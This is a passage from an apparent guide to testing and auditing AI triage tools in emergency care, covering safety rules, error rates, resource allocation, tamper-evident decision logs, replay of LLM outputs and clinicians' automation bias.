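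Testers can check this kind of rule completely. Oxygen saturation in whole percentages has 101 possible values, or 102 with "missing", and the model can propose five levels. That makes 510 combinations for an adult, and a computer can run them all in moments. If every one passes, the rule works whichever model proposes the level. It still depends on correct inputs, so it will not trigger if a nurse types 95 instead of 85.

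Fixed rules also protect only against dangers that someone has foreseen and that appear clearly in the data. In *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tried keyword and pattern rules on patients' text messages. The rules caught 10 of 165 hazards.

In another design, used in ALLMTS, an LLM fills in a guideline's steps and fixed logic derives the recommendation. The LLM can still misread an answer or start from the wrong guideline.

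Merely telling a model the rules is the weakest design, because nothing checks whether the model follows them. Basu and colleagues instructed three LLMs to put patient safety first and to err towards escalation. On 41 cases scripted by physicians, Claude Opus 4.7 caught 81.5% of hazards and GPT-5.5 caught 85.2%. On 2,000 real messages, they caught 29.7% and 32.1%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate fell from 29.6% to 1.8%. A safety prompt can therefore look effective on scripted cases and fail on real ones, although the instruction was too general to show how often an LLM would break a precise limit on a vital sign.

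| Design | What sets the final level | How to test it | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules after the model | Code | Run every combination of inputs | Wrong input, or a danger with no rule |
| Model fills in a guideline's steps | Fixed logic, using the model's answers | Check the choice of guideline, each answer and the final level | Correct steps in the wrong guideline |
| Model told the rules | The model | Sample many cases | The model ignores or misapplies a rule |

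A hospital can combine these designs, and code that enforces a few minimum levels can follow any model.

### The right steps on the wrong chart

A system can follow a rule perfectly and still go wrong, as a chatbot from the University of California San Diego shows. *Multi-agent self-triage system with medical flowcharts* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes the chatbot, which was built for the public from 100 flowcharts in an American Medical Association family medical guide. One LLM agent chooses a flowchart based on the person's age, sex and opening statement. A second interprets the person's replies to the chart's yes-or-no questions, and a third rewords those questions in friendly language. The chart then leads to advice such as self-care, an appointment or emergency treatment.

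The researchers tested the chatbot on text that other LLMs had written. It chose the correct chart for 84.66% of opening statements and handled 99.10% of 37,200 replies acceptably. Becker's Hospital Review gives almost the same figures for the version published in Nature Health in April 2026.

Interpreting replies accurately is less useful if the chatbot is following the wrong chart. About 15 in 100 conversations would start on the wrong one, often because the opening statement mentions related symptoms such as chest pain and shortness of breath. Suppose a man mentions both and the chatbot picks the breathlessness chart. It could interpret every reply correctly but never ask the question about his chest pain that would have sent him to hospital, and a check of each step would find no error. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the system cannot yet detect or recover from a wrong choice.

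Small error rates also accumulate over a conversation. If a chart takes six questions and errors are independent (both assumptions are illustrative), the chance of no wrong step is 0.991^6, or about 95%. With an 84.66% chance of choosing the correct chart, about 80% of conversations would have neither kind of error. The share of people who would receive unsafe advice is unknown, because the researchers tested chart choice and step-following separately and the wrong chart may still lead to suitable advice.

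The 99.10% figure also includes staying on the same question as an acceptable response. When replies were vague, the chatbot moved on correctly in only 23.5% of cases, and in nearly all the others it stayed on the question to confirm the answer. Confirming is sensible, but a woman who does not know whether she is more than three months pregnant would face the same question again because the charts have no branch for "don't know". Liu and colleagues suggest adding one, which could lead to a different question or to a clinician. If no chart fits, the chatbot tells the person to seek medical attention.

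The LLMs wrote each opening statement from the description of the chart that the chatbot then had to find. This gave the chatbot an advantage it would not have with real patients, who have no such description. Even so, accuracy ranged from 79.6% to 90.6% depending on which LLM had written the statements.

One remedy is to apply general danger rules to every patient, whichever chart the system selects. Another is to follow the three closest charts and take the most urgent advice. The correct chart was among those three for 95.29% of statements, but following all three would increase over-triage.

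### Retrieved guidelines and a harm index

An LLM may do better if it receives the relevant part of a guideline with each case. *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* (Wong and Wong, 2026) tests this with MECR-RAG, a system for Hong Kong's five-level triage scale. MECR-RAG retrieves up to two guideline sections and several similar past cases from a store of 3,000. The LLM assigns a provisional level from each source, then chooses a final level. No code enforces the guideline, so MECR-RAG still relies on the LLM to follow it, as a simpler prompt containing the rules would.

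On 236 past cases from one hospital, MECR-RAG reached a weighted kappa of 0.902 against a consensus of senior nurses, compared with 0.801 for the same LLM without retrieval. Retrieving guideline sections helped most with level 1 patients, while retrieving similar past cases helped most at levels 3 and 4, where written rules leave more to judgement.

Wong and Wong also calculated a harm index, which gives dangerous errors more weight. They used later events to sort 226 patients by severity. The system received 5 points for each patient with a life-threatening course it placed at level 4 or 5, 2 points for each patient it placed at those levels who needed admission or substantial acute treatment, and 1 point for each low-severity patient it placed at levels 1 to 3. The index is the total number of points per 100 patients.

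| Triage by | Patients needing admission or acute treatment at levels 4–5 (2 points each) | Low-severity patients at levels 1–3 (1 point each) | Total points | Harm index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 13 | 18 | 44 | 19.5 |
| LLM without retrieval | 8 | 30 | 46 | 20.3 |
| MECR-RAG | 6 | 19 | 31 | 13.7 |

Nobody made an error worth 5 points, so the ranking of the nurses and the LLM without retrieval depends on the 2-point weight, a judgement about how bad one kind of error is. With any weight above 2.4, the nurses would score worse than that LLM. MECR-RAG would still come first, although its advantage over the nurses could be due to chance (p = 0.29). The index measures only misplacement, since nobody recorded whether the assigned level harmed a patient.

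A low harm index cannot replace a performance floor. The senior nurses had placed 46 patients at levels 1 and 2. The LLM without retrieval put all 46 at those levels, while MECR-RAG put 43 (93.5%) there. A hospital with a floor of 95% would therefore reject MECR-RAG and accept the LLM without retrieval, which had the worst harm index. The difference is only three patients, but any weighted total allows fewer minor errors to make up for a serious one, which a clinical rule is meant to prevent.

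### When testers find no violations

For a design whose rules testers cannot check completely, they have to estimate the violation rate from a sample. Suppose they run 3,000 cases and find no violations. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding none in n independent cases is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

For 3,000 cases, the bound is about 0.1%. In a department with 60,000 visits a year, a test that finds no violations is therefore still compatible with about 60 violations a year.

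| Cases tested, no violations | 95% upper bound | Violations still possible in 60,000 visits |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 600 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 60 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 6 |
| 180,000 | 0.0017% | 1 |

One violation in 3,000 cases would raise the bound to about 0.16%, or 95 violations a year. Running 300 cases ten times each does not count as 3,000 tests, because repeated runs of the same case are not independent.

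If only 30 of the 3,000 patients had a saturation below 85%, the rule had only 30 chances to fail. A vendor could truthfully report no violations in 3,000 cases, yet the upper bound on the violation rate for patients with that finding would be about 10%. Testers should therefore ask how many cases triggered each rule.

Testers can also build a test set in which every case triggers the rule. Suppose a system passes 3,000 different cases of dangerously low oxygen saturation, and 1% of the department's visits, or 600 a year, involve such a reading. At a violation rate of no more than 0.1%, the department would expect fewer than one violation a year. This is a much stronger result from the same number of tests, provided the constructed cases resemble real ones.

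### What a sensitivity floor costs

The study by Basu and colleagues shows the effect of a floor on a difficult screening task. Its 2,000 messages came from 1,679 patients in three American states, all covered by Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Three physicians reviewed each message, and 165 messages described a hazard. The messages went to care teams and contained no measured vital signs, so the error rates do not apply to an emergency department, although the trade-off is the same.

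The researchers set two targets. A system that worked without clinicians had to reach 0.80 for both sensitivity and specificity. A system whose alerts clinicians would review had to meet a minimum sensitivity, with no minimum specificity. None of the 13 tools met the first target, and neither did any of 217 ways of pooling their votes or 156 two-stage combinations. The table gives the best specificity for each minimum sensitivity. The alert counts for all rows except 0.85 are calculated from the study's figures.

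| Sensitivity floor | Sensitivity reached | Best specificity | Alerts per 1,000 messages | Hazards missed per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.800 | 0.359 | 654 | 16.5 |
| 0.85 | 0.855 | 0.282 | 729 | 12 |
| 0.90 | 0.903 | 0.191 | 817 | 8 |
| 0.95 | 0.952 | 0.098 | 906 | 4 |

At a sensitivity of 0.855, staff would have to review 729 of every 1,000 messages. About 70 of those would describe a hazard, so nine in ten alerts would be false. The 271 unreviewed messages would contain another 12 hazards. Reviewing 729 messages at random would catch about 73% of the hazards, so the tool improves on chance by roughly 13 percentage points.

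The researchers did not measure staff time. If each review took two minutes, the tool would save about nine hours per 1,000 messages compared with reading everything, but it would miss 12 hazards. That is a poor trade-off for a team that already reads every message promptly. A team with a backlog it cannot clear might still gain by reading the flagged messages first.

Even these figures are optimistic, because the researchers chose the thresholds in the table using the same messages on which they measured performance. The figures are also subject to chance. The confidence interval for 0.855 runs from 0.793 to 0.900, so that setting would fail a rule that the lower limit must be at least 0.85. The next setting would narrowly fail too, with a lower limit of 0.848. Only the last of the four settings would pass, and it flags about nine messages in ten.

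A floor can also conflict with staffing limits. If a team can review only 500 of every 1,000 messages, none of these tools meets even the 0.80 floor. The hospital then has to find more staff, accept a lower floor or reject the tool. It should make that choice openly instead of letting someone adjust the operating threshold until staff can handle the alerts.

### Six urgent patients and four bays

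A triage system can make accurate predictions and still exceed its resource limits. For example, a risk model may correctly identify six level 2 patients but send each of them to a monitored bay when only four are open. Prediction estimates what may happen to each patient, but assigning resources requires comparing all the patients to decide who gets which resource.

Suppose the six invented patients below have these chances of deteriorating in the next hour.

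| Patient | Risk in the waiting room | Risk in a monitored bay | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 30% | 10% | 20 points |
| Q | 24% | 20% | 4 points |
| R | 18% | 6% | 12 points |
| S | 15% | 5% | 10 points |
| T | 12% | 3% | 9 points |
| U | 8% | 4% | 4 points |

If the system gives the bays to the patients at highest risk, they go to P, Q, R and S, and the six patients' resulting risks add up to 0.61 expected deteriorations. If it gives them to the patients who benefit most, T replaces Q and the total falls to 0.56. Both plans respect the limit, but the second leaves Q, who has the second-highest risk, in the waiting room.

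A hospital could reasonably reject the second plan. Many clinicians would object to leaving Q outside, and the calculation requires an estimate of how much a bay helps each patient. A risk model trained on past records predicts outcomes under the care patients usually receive, not how much a bay would change those outcomes. A vendor that calls its assignments "optimal" should therefore explain what they optimise and how it estimated the benefit.

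Testers should also look closely at who gets the last bay. Under the first plan, S gets the fourth bay ahead of T because their estimates differ by three percentage points, and a small change in either estimate could reverse the order. Whichever plan the hospital chooses, the two patients without bays stay at level 2, and the system should prompt a nurse to reassess them.

### Trials of ambulance allocation

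In *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026) reported a randomised trial in Sweden. It covered 1,245 situations between 2021 and 2024 in which patients needing an ambulance outnumbered the ambulances available. All the patients were adults whom a nurse had already given a low priority. A risk model scored each one from the call record, and in half of the situations the dispatcher's screen marked the patient with the highest score. The dispatcher still decided where to send the first available ambulance, after consulting the nurses.

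The researchers counted a decision as correct if the ambulance went to the patient whose vital signs later proved the most abnormal, or to one of the patients tied for most abnormal. Dispatchers were correct in 68.3% of shortages with the marking and 62.5% without it, a difference of about one correct choice in every 17. Random choice would have been correct 55.7% of the time.

The evidence for an effect is borderline (odds ratio 1.28, 95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.63). The trial stopped short of its planned 1,500 situations, and Spangler and colleagues warn that a different random seed for filling in missing vital signs can make the result statistically non-significant. The trial measured who received the ambulance first, not whether patients recovered better. Dispatchers left out situations in which distance or other logistics should decide, so the trial tested the ranking of patients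 by risk, not ambulance allocation as a whole.

Little else has reached live use. In *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, Lee, Kim and Chang (2026) found 18 studies published since 2021, five of them on dispatch decisions. Of those five, only the Swedish trial was randomised. Three others used only past data to test an ambulance-routing system, a tool to support the delivery of defibrillators by drone, and a model of which traffic accidents need an emergency response. The fifth used only scenarios to test an LLM that picks the most urgent ambulance request. A second randomised trial in the review looked at recognising cardiac arrest during calls, and the two trials together showed no consistent improvement.

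The admission models described earlier predict which patients will need a hospital bed but do not assign beds. Their accuracy is not evidence that an allocation system would stay within the number of available beds or give the last one to the right patient. A hospital can test both before it lets the software assign beds, by running the software on records of its own past shifts, including which beds were open at each hour. This simulation cannot show how staff would respond to the assignments.

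## Building an audit trail that can reconstruct a decision

A hospital can rerun a past shift only if it kept a record of who was waiting and which beds were open. Records matter just as much for a single triage decision. A family may question the decision months later, after the nurse has forgotten it and the vendor has replaced the software. An audit trail, the time-stamped record of a decision, is adequate if someone who was not there can use it to establish what information the system had, what it recommended, what the nurse saw and did, and what happened to the patient afterwards.

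Hospitals' existing records rarely meet this test. Noori, Boussina and colleagues point out in *A global log for medical AI* (2025) that electronic health record systems log what staff do in them but not how staff use AI models. They propose MedLog, a standard format in which every use of a model creates its own record. The software writes the first part when the model starts and adds the output, the outcome and any feedback later. If the model crashes before producing an output, the record still exists, so a reviewer could see why a nurse had no recommendation.

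### What to record and why

The list below adapts MedLog's fields to triage and adds the rules the system applied. *ClinGuard* (2026), a proposed governance framework for clinical AI, includes those rules in each decision record.

| Field | Why an investigator needs it |
|---|---|
| Patient, visit and event identifiers | To link the recommendation to the right patient and to later events |
| Each input value, with the times of measurement and entry | To see whether the system used an old or mistyped value |
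| Missing inputs | To distinguish "takes no drugs" from "nobody asked" |
| Model version and operating threshold | To know which software produced the score, and why that score led to that level |
| Safety rules checked, with each result | To see whether a rule raised the level, did not apply or lacked data |
| Recommendation and explanation as displayed, with the display time | To establish what the nurse could have seen before deciding |
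| User, final level and time | To know who decided, and when |
| Reason for any override | To learn what the nurse knew that the software did not |
| Times of first assessment and treatment | To measure how long the patient waited |
| Outcome | To find out whether the patient came to harm |

The patient's outcome is usually the last item added to the log. *Validation is not enough*, a study of how clinical AI deteriorates after its introduction, notes that a transfer to intensive care appears in the data within hours or days, but a confirmed sepsis diagnosis can take weeks. The log must therefore allow additions long after the visit, without letting anyone overwrite earlier entries.

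The log for an LLM also needs to record the full prompt (including instructions the nurse never sees), the documents the system retrieved, settings such as temperature, and the exact model version. It should identify each document by edition as well as title, or keep a copy, because the hospital may later revise the document.

A hosted model's name may not identify its version, because providers can update the model without notice. OpenAI returns a "system fingerprint" to help users track such changes, as *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes. *Large Language Model Recommendations for Empiric Antibiotics Versus Clinician Prescribing* recorded a fixed prompt template and the model identifier that OpenAI's service returned, "gpt-5.2". That identifier is better than "ChatGPT", but a triage log should also keep the fingerprint when the provider supplies one.

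### One patient from arrival to outcome

The record below is invented. It concerns the 62-year-old man with diabetes, in a department where a risk model advises the nurse.

| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 14:02 | Reception registers his arrival: "weak and light-headed" |
| 14:05 | Nurse measures heart rate 104, respiratory rate 18, oxygen saturation 97%, blood sugar 74 mg/dL; no temperature |
| 14:06 | Nurse enters these values and lists a sulfonylurea |
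| 14:07:10 | Model version 3.2 calculates a risk of 0.17; the threshold for level 2 is 0.15; the low-oxygen rule does not apply |
| 14:07:12 | Screen displays "Level 2: takes a sulfonylurea, blood sugar at low end of normal, heart rate raised" |
| 14:08:03 | Nurse assigns level 3; reason: "alert, blood sugar normal" |
| 16:05 | Nurse finds him hard to rouse, with a blood sugar of 32 mg/dL, and raises him to level 1 |
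| 16:09 | Doctor gives dextrose into a vein |
| 21:30 | He goes home |

An investigator can see that the system had the important facts and recommended level 2. The recommendation was on the screen for 51 seconds before the nurse chose level 3, and she gave a clinical reason. Nearly two hours then passed before anyone found him deteriorating. The record cannot prove that she read the screen, or that level 2 would have prevented the episode.

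Suppose the log had no model version, and the vendor had replaced version 3.1 with 3.2 that morning. Nobody could tell whether the hospital had tested the software that assessed this man, or whether 0.17 was the score it should have produced. If version 3.2 later turned out to be faulty, the hospital could not reliably identify the other patients that version had assessed.

Suppose the log records the version but not when the recommendation was displayed. The model finished at 14:07:10 and the nurse chose level 3 at 14:08:03, but a slow network might have delayed the recommendation until 14:08:30. Her reason for choosing level 3 would make sense in either case, so the investigator could not tell whether she rejected the advice or chose before seeing it. The hospital would not know whether to review her training or repair the network, and it might wrongly count her decision as an override.

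### Replaying the decision

A replay test checks whether the record is complete. The tester runs the stored inputs through the same version of the software and compares the result with the stored output. A fixed risk model should calculate 0.17 again. If it does not, the log has probably omitted an input or named the wrong version. A hospital can run this test on a random sample of records every month to find gaps before it has to investigate a death. The vendor must keep old versions working to make this possible.

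With a hosted LLM, replay can fail even when the record is complete and unaltered. The main cause is the small rounding differences described earlier. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces these to changes in batch size, the number of requests the server processes together. The researchers sent one prompt to an LLM 1,000 times at a temperature of zero and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued one way and eight another. Replay is therefore more likely to reproduce a bare triage level than a long explanation.

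Decisions about borderline patients are the hardest to replay and the ones people are most likely to dispute. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured variation between repeated runs across several models and processors, and found that it hardly affected tokens with a probability close to 0 or 1 but had a significant effect on those between 0.2 and 0.8. If a model gives triage level "2" a probability of 0.55 and "3" a probability of 0.45, a replay may well return a different level from the original.

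A hospital that runs its own LLM can avoid the problem, but the model will run more slowly. When Thinking Machines Lab changed the calculations so that batch size no longer affected them, all 1,000 texts were identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar option in SGLang, software for running LLMs. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes another method, LLM-42, which enforces exact repetition only for the requests that need it, so a hospital could limit the slowdown to triage. Results can still change with the processor or the supporting software, so the log should record both.

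If exact replay is impossible, the tester can run the case 30 times and count how often the stored triage level appears. If it appears in 12 runs, the system plausibly gave it. If it never appears, the 95% upper bound on its rate is about 10%, so either the original answer was unusual or something has changed.

Even if a replay fails, the stored output in an intact log proves what the system recommended at 14:07 and, together with the display entry, what was on the nurse's screen.

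### Why an explanation is not a record

The explanation on the screen belongs in the log because it may have influenced the nurse, but it does not prove why the model recommended level 2. *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (2026) illustrates this problem with an imagined clinic. The clinic first fast-tracks anyone who reaches 2 on a simple score, and staff can check how each factor changes the total. It then adds an LLM assistant. When a nurse updates a patient's troponin, a blood marker of heart damage, from "pending" to "elevated", the assistant's advice and reasons both change, but staff have no fixed set of factors to check them against.

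Experiments also show that correct answers can come with misleading reasons. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) tested LLMs on 150 medical licensing questions and measured whether the reasons they gave had actually influenced their answers. Correct answers often scored lower on this measure than incorrect ones. The study did not use triage cases, but its result means that a hospital cannot assume an accurate system gives the real reasons for its answers.

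Clinicians' approval is weak evidence too. *TRIAGE* (2026) presents an LLM method for predicting risk from medical records. Two clinicians rated written explanations from several systems, and their ratings did not match the quality of the predictions. The much smaller TRIAGE model scored 59.0 for its risk estimates, compared with 49.3 for GPT-5.1 (higher is better), but the paper acknowledges that TRIAGE's explanations still fell short.

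With a complete record, a tester can check directly whether the displayed reason affected the recommendation. In the invented case, the tester could delete the sulfonylurea from the stored inputs and run version 3.2 again. If the risk fell from 0.17 to 0.09, the drug contributed to the recommendation. If it stayed at 0.17, the displayed reason was probably wrong. Several factors can each be enough to keep a patient at level 2, so the tester should compare scores as well as levels, and remove factors in combination. If the model is an LLM, the tester should run each set of inputs several times, as with matched pairs.

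ALLMTS, the telephone system that executes a guideline, avoids part of this problem because its log can show which question decided the level, but the LLM's reason for answering "yes" to that question is still uncertain.

### Protecting the log from alteration

After a death, someone may have a motive to change the record. A common protection is a hash chain. A hash is a short code that software calculates from a piece of data, and changing even one character of the data produces a different code. In the chain, each log entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If someone changed the patient's triage level from 3 to 2, the hash of that entry would no longer match the copy in the next one. *AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) presents a small open software library that uses such a chain to record the steps behind a conclusion, including the documents an LLM retrieved.

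A simple hash chain cannot reveal that its last entries have been deleted, because the remaining entries still form a valid chain. *PerceptFence* (2026), which describes a privacy filter for AI assistants that view a user's screen, acknowledges that its own check detects changed or reordered entries but accepts a log missing its last ones. An administrator with full control of the log could also rewrite an entry and recalculate every hash after it.

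Both kinds of tampering become detectable if the hospital regularly sends the latest hash and the number of entries to an outside body that its administrators do not control. *An auditable and source-verified framework for clinical AI decision support* proposes a more elaborate version, in which several institutions share a ledger of hashes while the clinical data stay in separate secure storage. For one hospital, sending the hash and entry count to an independent organisation each day would be simpler.

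No chain can reveal that an entry was false from the start or was never written. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) addresses the risk of loss by testing whether a record survives a failure after the software has confirmed saving it. A triage system also needs a plan for a network failure. MedLog can store records on the local device and send them when the connection returns, so the nurse does not have to wait for the log.

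### Access, privacy and retention

A triage log contains health data and a detailed account of how individual nurses work. Noori and colleagues recommend limiting access by role and logging who opens the records. They also suggest storing references to clinical data instead of copies, which reduces the harm if someone steals the log. But a reference shows only what the medical record contains now. If a nurse corrected a blood sugar value the next day, an investigator would see a number the model never used. So either the medical record must preserve earlier values or the log must keep its own copy.

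A hash can prove that a surviving copy of the data is unchanged, but nobody can recover lost data from it. It may not keep the data secret either, because anyone can calculate the hash of every possible eight-digit patient number and look for a match. *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (2025) points out that the size of a record can also reveal information, since an unusually large one may indicate imaging or long clinical notes. The paper proposes making every piece of audit evidence the same size.

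A hospital has to set its own retention period, since the EU's legal minimum is only six months. Noori and colleagues describe a tiered approach in which a hospital keeps detailed traces during a pilot and after major updates, then records them only for a sample of cases or for high-risk ones, and deletes them sooner than the summaries. This works for monitoring trends but poorly for investigating individual patients' cases. With a 10% sample, nine out of ten complaints would concern a patient with no detailed trace. Selecting high-risk cases could be worse, because a patient whom the model wrongly rated as low-risk would have no detailed trace. A safer policy is to keep every field in the table above for every patient, plus the prompt and retrieved documents if the system uses an LLM, for as long as the hospital keeps the medical record. The hospital can save storage by keeping less of the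 bulky technical data that nobody needs to reconstruct the decision.

### Following the bed as well as the patient

An investigator cannot tell from one patient's record why another patient got the last monitored bay. In the earlier example of six patients and four bays, they would need all six risk scores, the number of open bays and the rule that ranked the patients.

Gao and Xie (2026), in *Equity at the point of care*, propose an audit of this kind for obstetric emergencies such as severe bleeding after birth. It applies to fixed warning scores, risk models and systems that allocate beds or operating rooms. The audit follows each case through five time stamps:

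- **T1:** an alert reaches a named team that can act on it
- **T2:** a qualified clinician starts to assess the patient
- **T3:** staff start the treatment pathway
- **T4:** a resource is ready, with separate times for blood, operating room, monitored bed and transfer
- **T5:** the patient reaches definitive care, such as surgery or intensive care

The audit then links these times, which are strictly defined, to the patient's outcome. Blood, for example, counts as ready when it is at the bedside, not when the blood bank releases it. For systems that rank patients, the hospital must also log the state of the queue and review which patients lost priority when demand was high.

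Each interval that exceeds its target gets one reason code. The codes cover missing documentation (E0), the patient's choice (E1), a medical reason (E2), lack of capacity (E3), a failed handover (E4), an administrative obstacle (E5) and a data or IT failure (E6). Repeated delays must lead to a corrective action with an owner and a deadline. A family that disputes a delay can ask for a review of the time stamps within seven days and receive a short written summary.

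Gao and Xie illustrate the method with 16 invented alerts for bleeding, half of them for women transferred from another hospital. The median time from alert to blood at the bedside was 22 minutes for women who came directly and 38 minutes for those transferred. The 90th percentiles, the times within which blood reached nine in ten patients, were 55 and 120 minutes. Staff acknowledged one transferred woman's alert but did not treat her until she deteriorated, and nobody recorded why, so the case received E0. With only eight patients in each group, one or two slow cases could account for most of the gap at the 90th percentile, so a real department would need far more data.

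Gao and Xie propose the audit but report no results from its use. It is unclear whether different reviewers would choose the same reason code. A department might record a delay as a lack of capacity when a failed handover had also contributed, and the code determines who has to fix the problem.

### What audits of working systems have found

The most detailed published logs come from uses close to triage. Noori and colleagues applied MedLog to four systems, including BEACON, which warns of organ failure in an intensive care unit in Bern, Switzerland. BEACON's log held 223,840 records from 212 admissions. It showed that, among patients who deteriorated within the next eight hours, the average predicted risk was 0.18 when the last laboratory result was less than two hours old, but 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old. The model had partly learned to use a recent test as a sign that doctors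 were worried. A doctor could have mistaken the falling score for an improvement in the patient.

Earlier tests on past data had found only a minor effect, because they excluded times with missing blood pressure or lactate measurements. The log revealed the problem because it included the age of each result. A triage model could make a similar error with a blood sugar reading that an ambulance crew took an hour earlier.

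The Bern log also shows that time stamps alone cannot establish why a doctor ordered a test. Doctors ordered a lactate test within four hours after 74% of alarms, compared with 60% at similar times without an alarm. The alarms may have prompted the extra tests, or the doctors may have noticed the same deterioration independently.

A log can also miss the most important errors by design. In Ho Chi Minh City, Vietnam, a system that monitored tetanus patients created a record only when the estimated probability of severe disease passed 50%, so the log omitted severe cases scored at or below that threshold. Clinicians annotated only 1,105 of the 3,406 records, which left the other two-thirds without a human judgement for comparison. A triage log should include every recommendation, especially those for levels 4 and 5.

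In San Diego, California, an LLM answered questions about patients' records for sepsis quality reports. It ran several times on each question, the majority answer was used, and the log kept each run. All runs agreed for 83.6% of patient-question pairs, but agreement was lower for questions that required interpretation, such as whether the patient had an infection. A log that stored only the majority answer would not have shown these disagreements.

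Staff do not always supply the fields that depend on them. Tănase, Mureșan and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Legal Literacy and Procedure-Concordant Use of an AI-Enabled Early-Warning System*, audited ten uses of an early-warning system by each of 87 nurses at a Romanian hospital. The hospital's own procedure required nurses to document the following:

| Requirement | Nurses who met it |
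|---|---|
| Record that a person had checked the output | 74 of 87 |
| Record the tool and its version | 66 of 87 |
| Report every output that conflicted with the patient's condition | 38 of the 61 who had such an output |

Compliance with the version requirement ranged from 23 of 24 nurses in emergency areas to 8 of 18 on surgical wards. Software can record its own version, so a hospital has little reason to give nurses that task. The audit also linked six nurses to transfers of identifiable patient data to unapproved AI tools. Four cases came from network monitoring and two from nursing notes, so the early-warning system's own log would not have been enough to find them. The study covered only the nurses responsible for documenting alerts at one hospital.

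Most published evaluations report less than these audits do. The review *Artificial intelligence-driven decision support for patients with acute respiratory failure* found that none of the clinical evaluations it assessed reported whether errors came from the model, the equipment or the user. Only four of the 50 studies reviewed in *Performance of predictive AI-based clinical decision support systems across clinical domains* reported how often clinicians overrode the alerts.

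## Designing the override and measuring its effect

An override protects patients only if nurses reject the system's wrong recommendations and keep its right ones. A nurse may accept a wrong triage level because a computer proposed it, which is automation bias, or dismiss a right one because she distrusts the software. A design that reduces one of these errors can increase the other, so a hospital has to measure both.

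### Accepting bad advice and rejecting good advice

Automation bias takes two forms, which *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* calls commission and omission errors. In a commission error, a clinician follows wrong advice despite having evidence against it, as when a triage nurse sends a grey, sweating man to the waiting room because the system recommends level 4. In an omission error, a clinician fails to act because the system gave no prompt, as when a nurse stops looking for signs of sepsis because no alert has appeared.

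Wrong AI suggestions can greatly reduce radiologists' accuracy, even among the very experienced. The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms graded correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

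Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, gave 59 nurses and nine physicians 21 short written cases each, with a diagnosis and recommendation from an LLM. The researchers had deliberately made 11 of the recommendations wrong. The same participants accepted 374 of 748 wrong recommendations (50%) and rejected 112 of 680 right ones (16%). They also rated their trust in each recommendation before learning whether it was right. On average they trusted the wrong ones less but still accepted half of them, so a hospital cannot rely on a survey of nurses' trust to predict what they will do.

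The exact rates do not carry over to triage. The cases resembled primary care, nobody verified the participants' credentials, and a hospital would be unlikely to buy a system that is wrong more often than right. If a system rarely made errors, nurses might accept a larger share of them, because they would have less reason to stay alert.

Evidence from practice is mixed. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's misreading of an ECG as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases. In 10%, patients received unnecessary drugs as a result. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with real patients, compared physicians' notes from consultations prepared with and without a chatbot's help and found no detectable difference. That is evidence against wholesale copying, but it does not show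 what the physicians did when the chatbot was wrong.

Clinicians also leave good advice unused. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) compared physicians who could use an LLM with physicians who had only conventional resources. The median scores were 76% and 74%, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, while the LLM alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the conventional group. Some of that missed benefit may reflect clumsy prompting rather than distrust, but outright distrust exists too. *Artificial intelligence in emergency department triage* (Petrica, Marza and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 151 professionals and students and identified a cautious group in which 6 of the 20 medical respondents thought AI could play no role in emergency triage.

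### Whether the nurse decides first

A triage screen can show its recommendation as soon as the nurse has entered the patient's data, or it can wait until she has chosen a level herself. The second design gives her a judgement of her own to compare with the system's. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* reports that deciding first made trainee teachers less likely to follow misleading advice. It also warns that people may become attached to their first answer and ignore good advice. Patients seem to prefer the clinician to decide first. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, people's aversion to diagnostic AI disappeared when the physician formed an independent view before looking at the output.

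The best direct comparison among clinicians does not clearly favour showing them the AI's analysis before or after they give their own answer. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues had 70 physicians work through written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Physicians who saw its analysis first scored 85%. Those who answered first and then revised scored 82%, up from 75% for their unaided answers. The 3-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, physicians who saw the analysis first scored 8.9 points higher.

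The researchers had not planted errors in that analysis, and GPT-4 alone scored at least as well as the physicians it assisted, so following it more closely was usually a good idea. The trial cannot show which order is safer when the advice is wrong, which is when a hospital needs the override to work.

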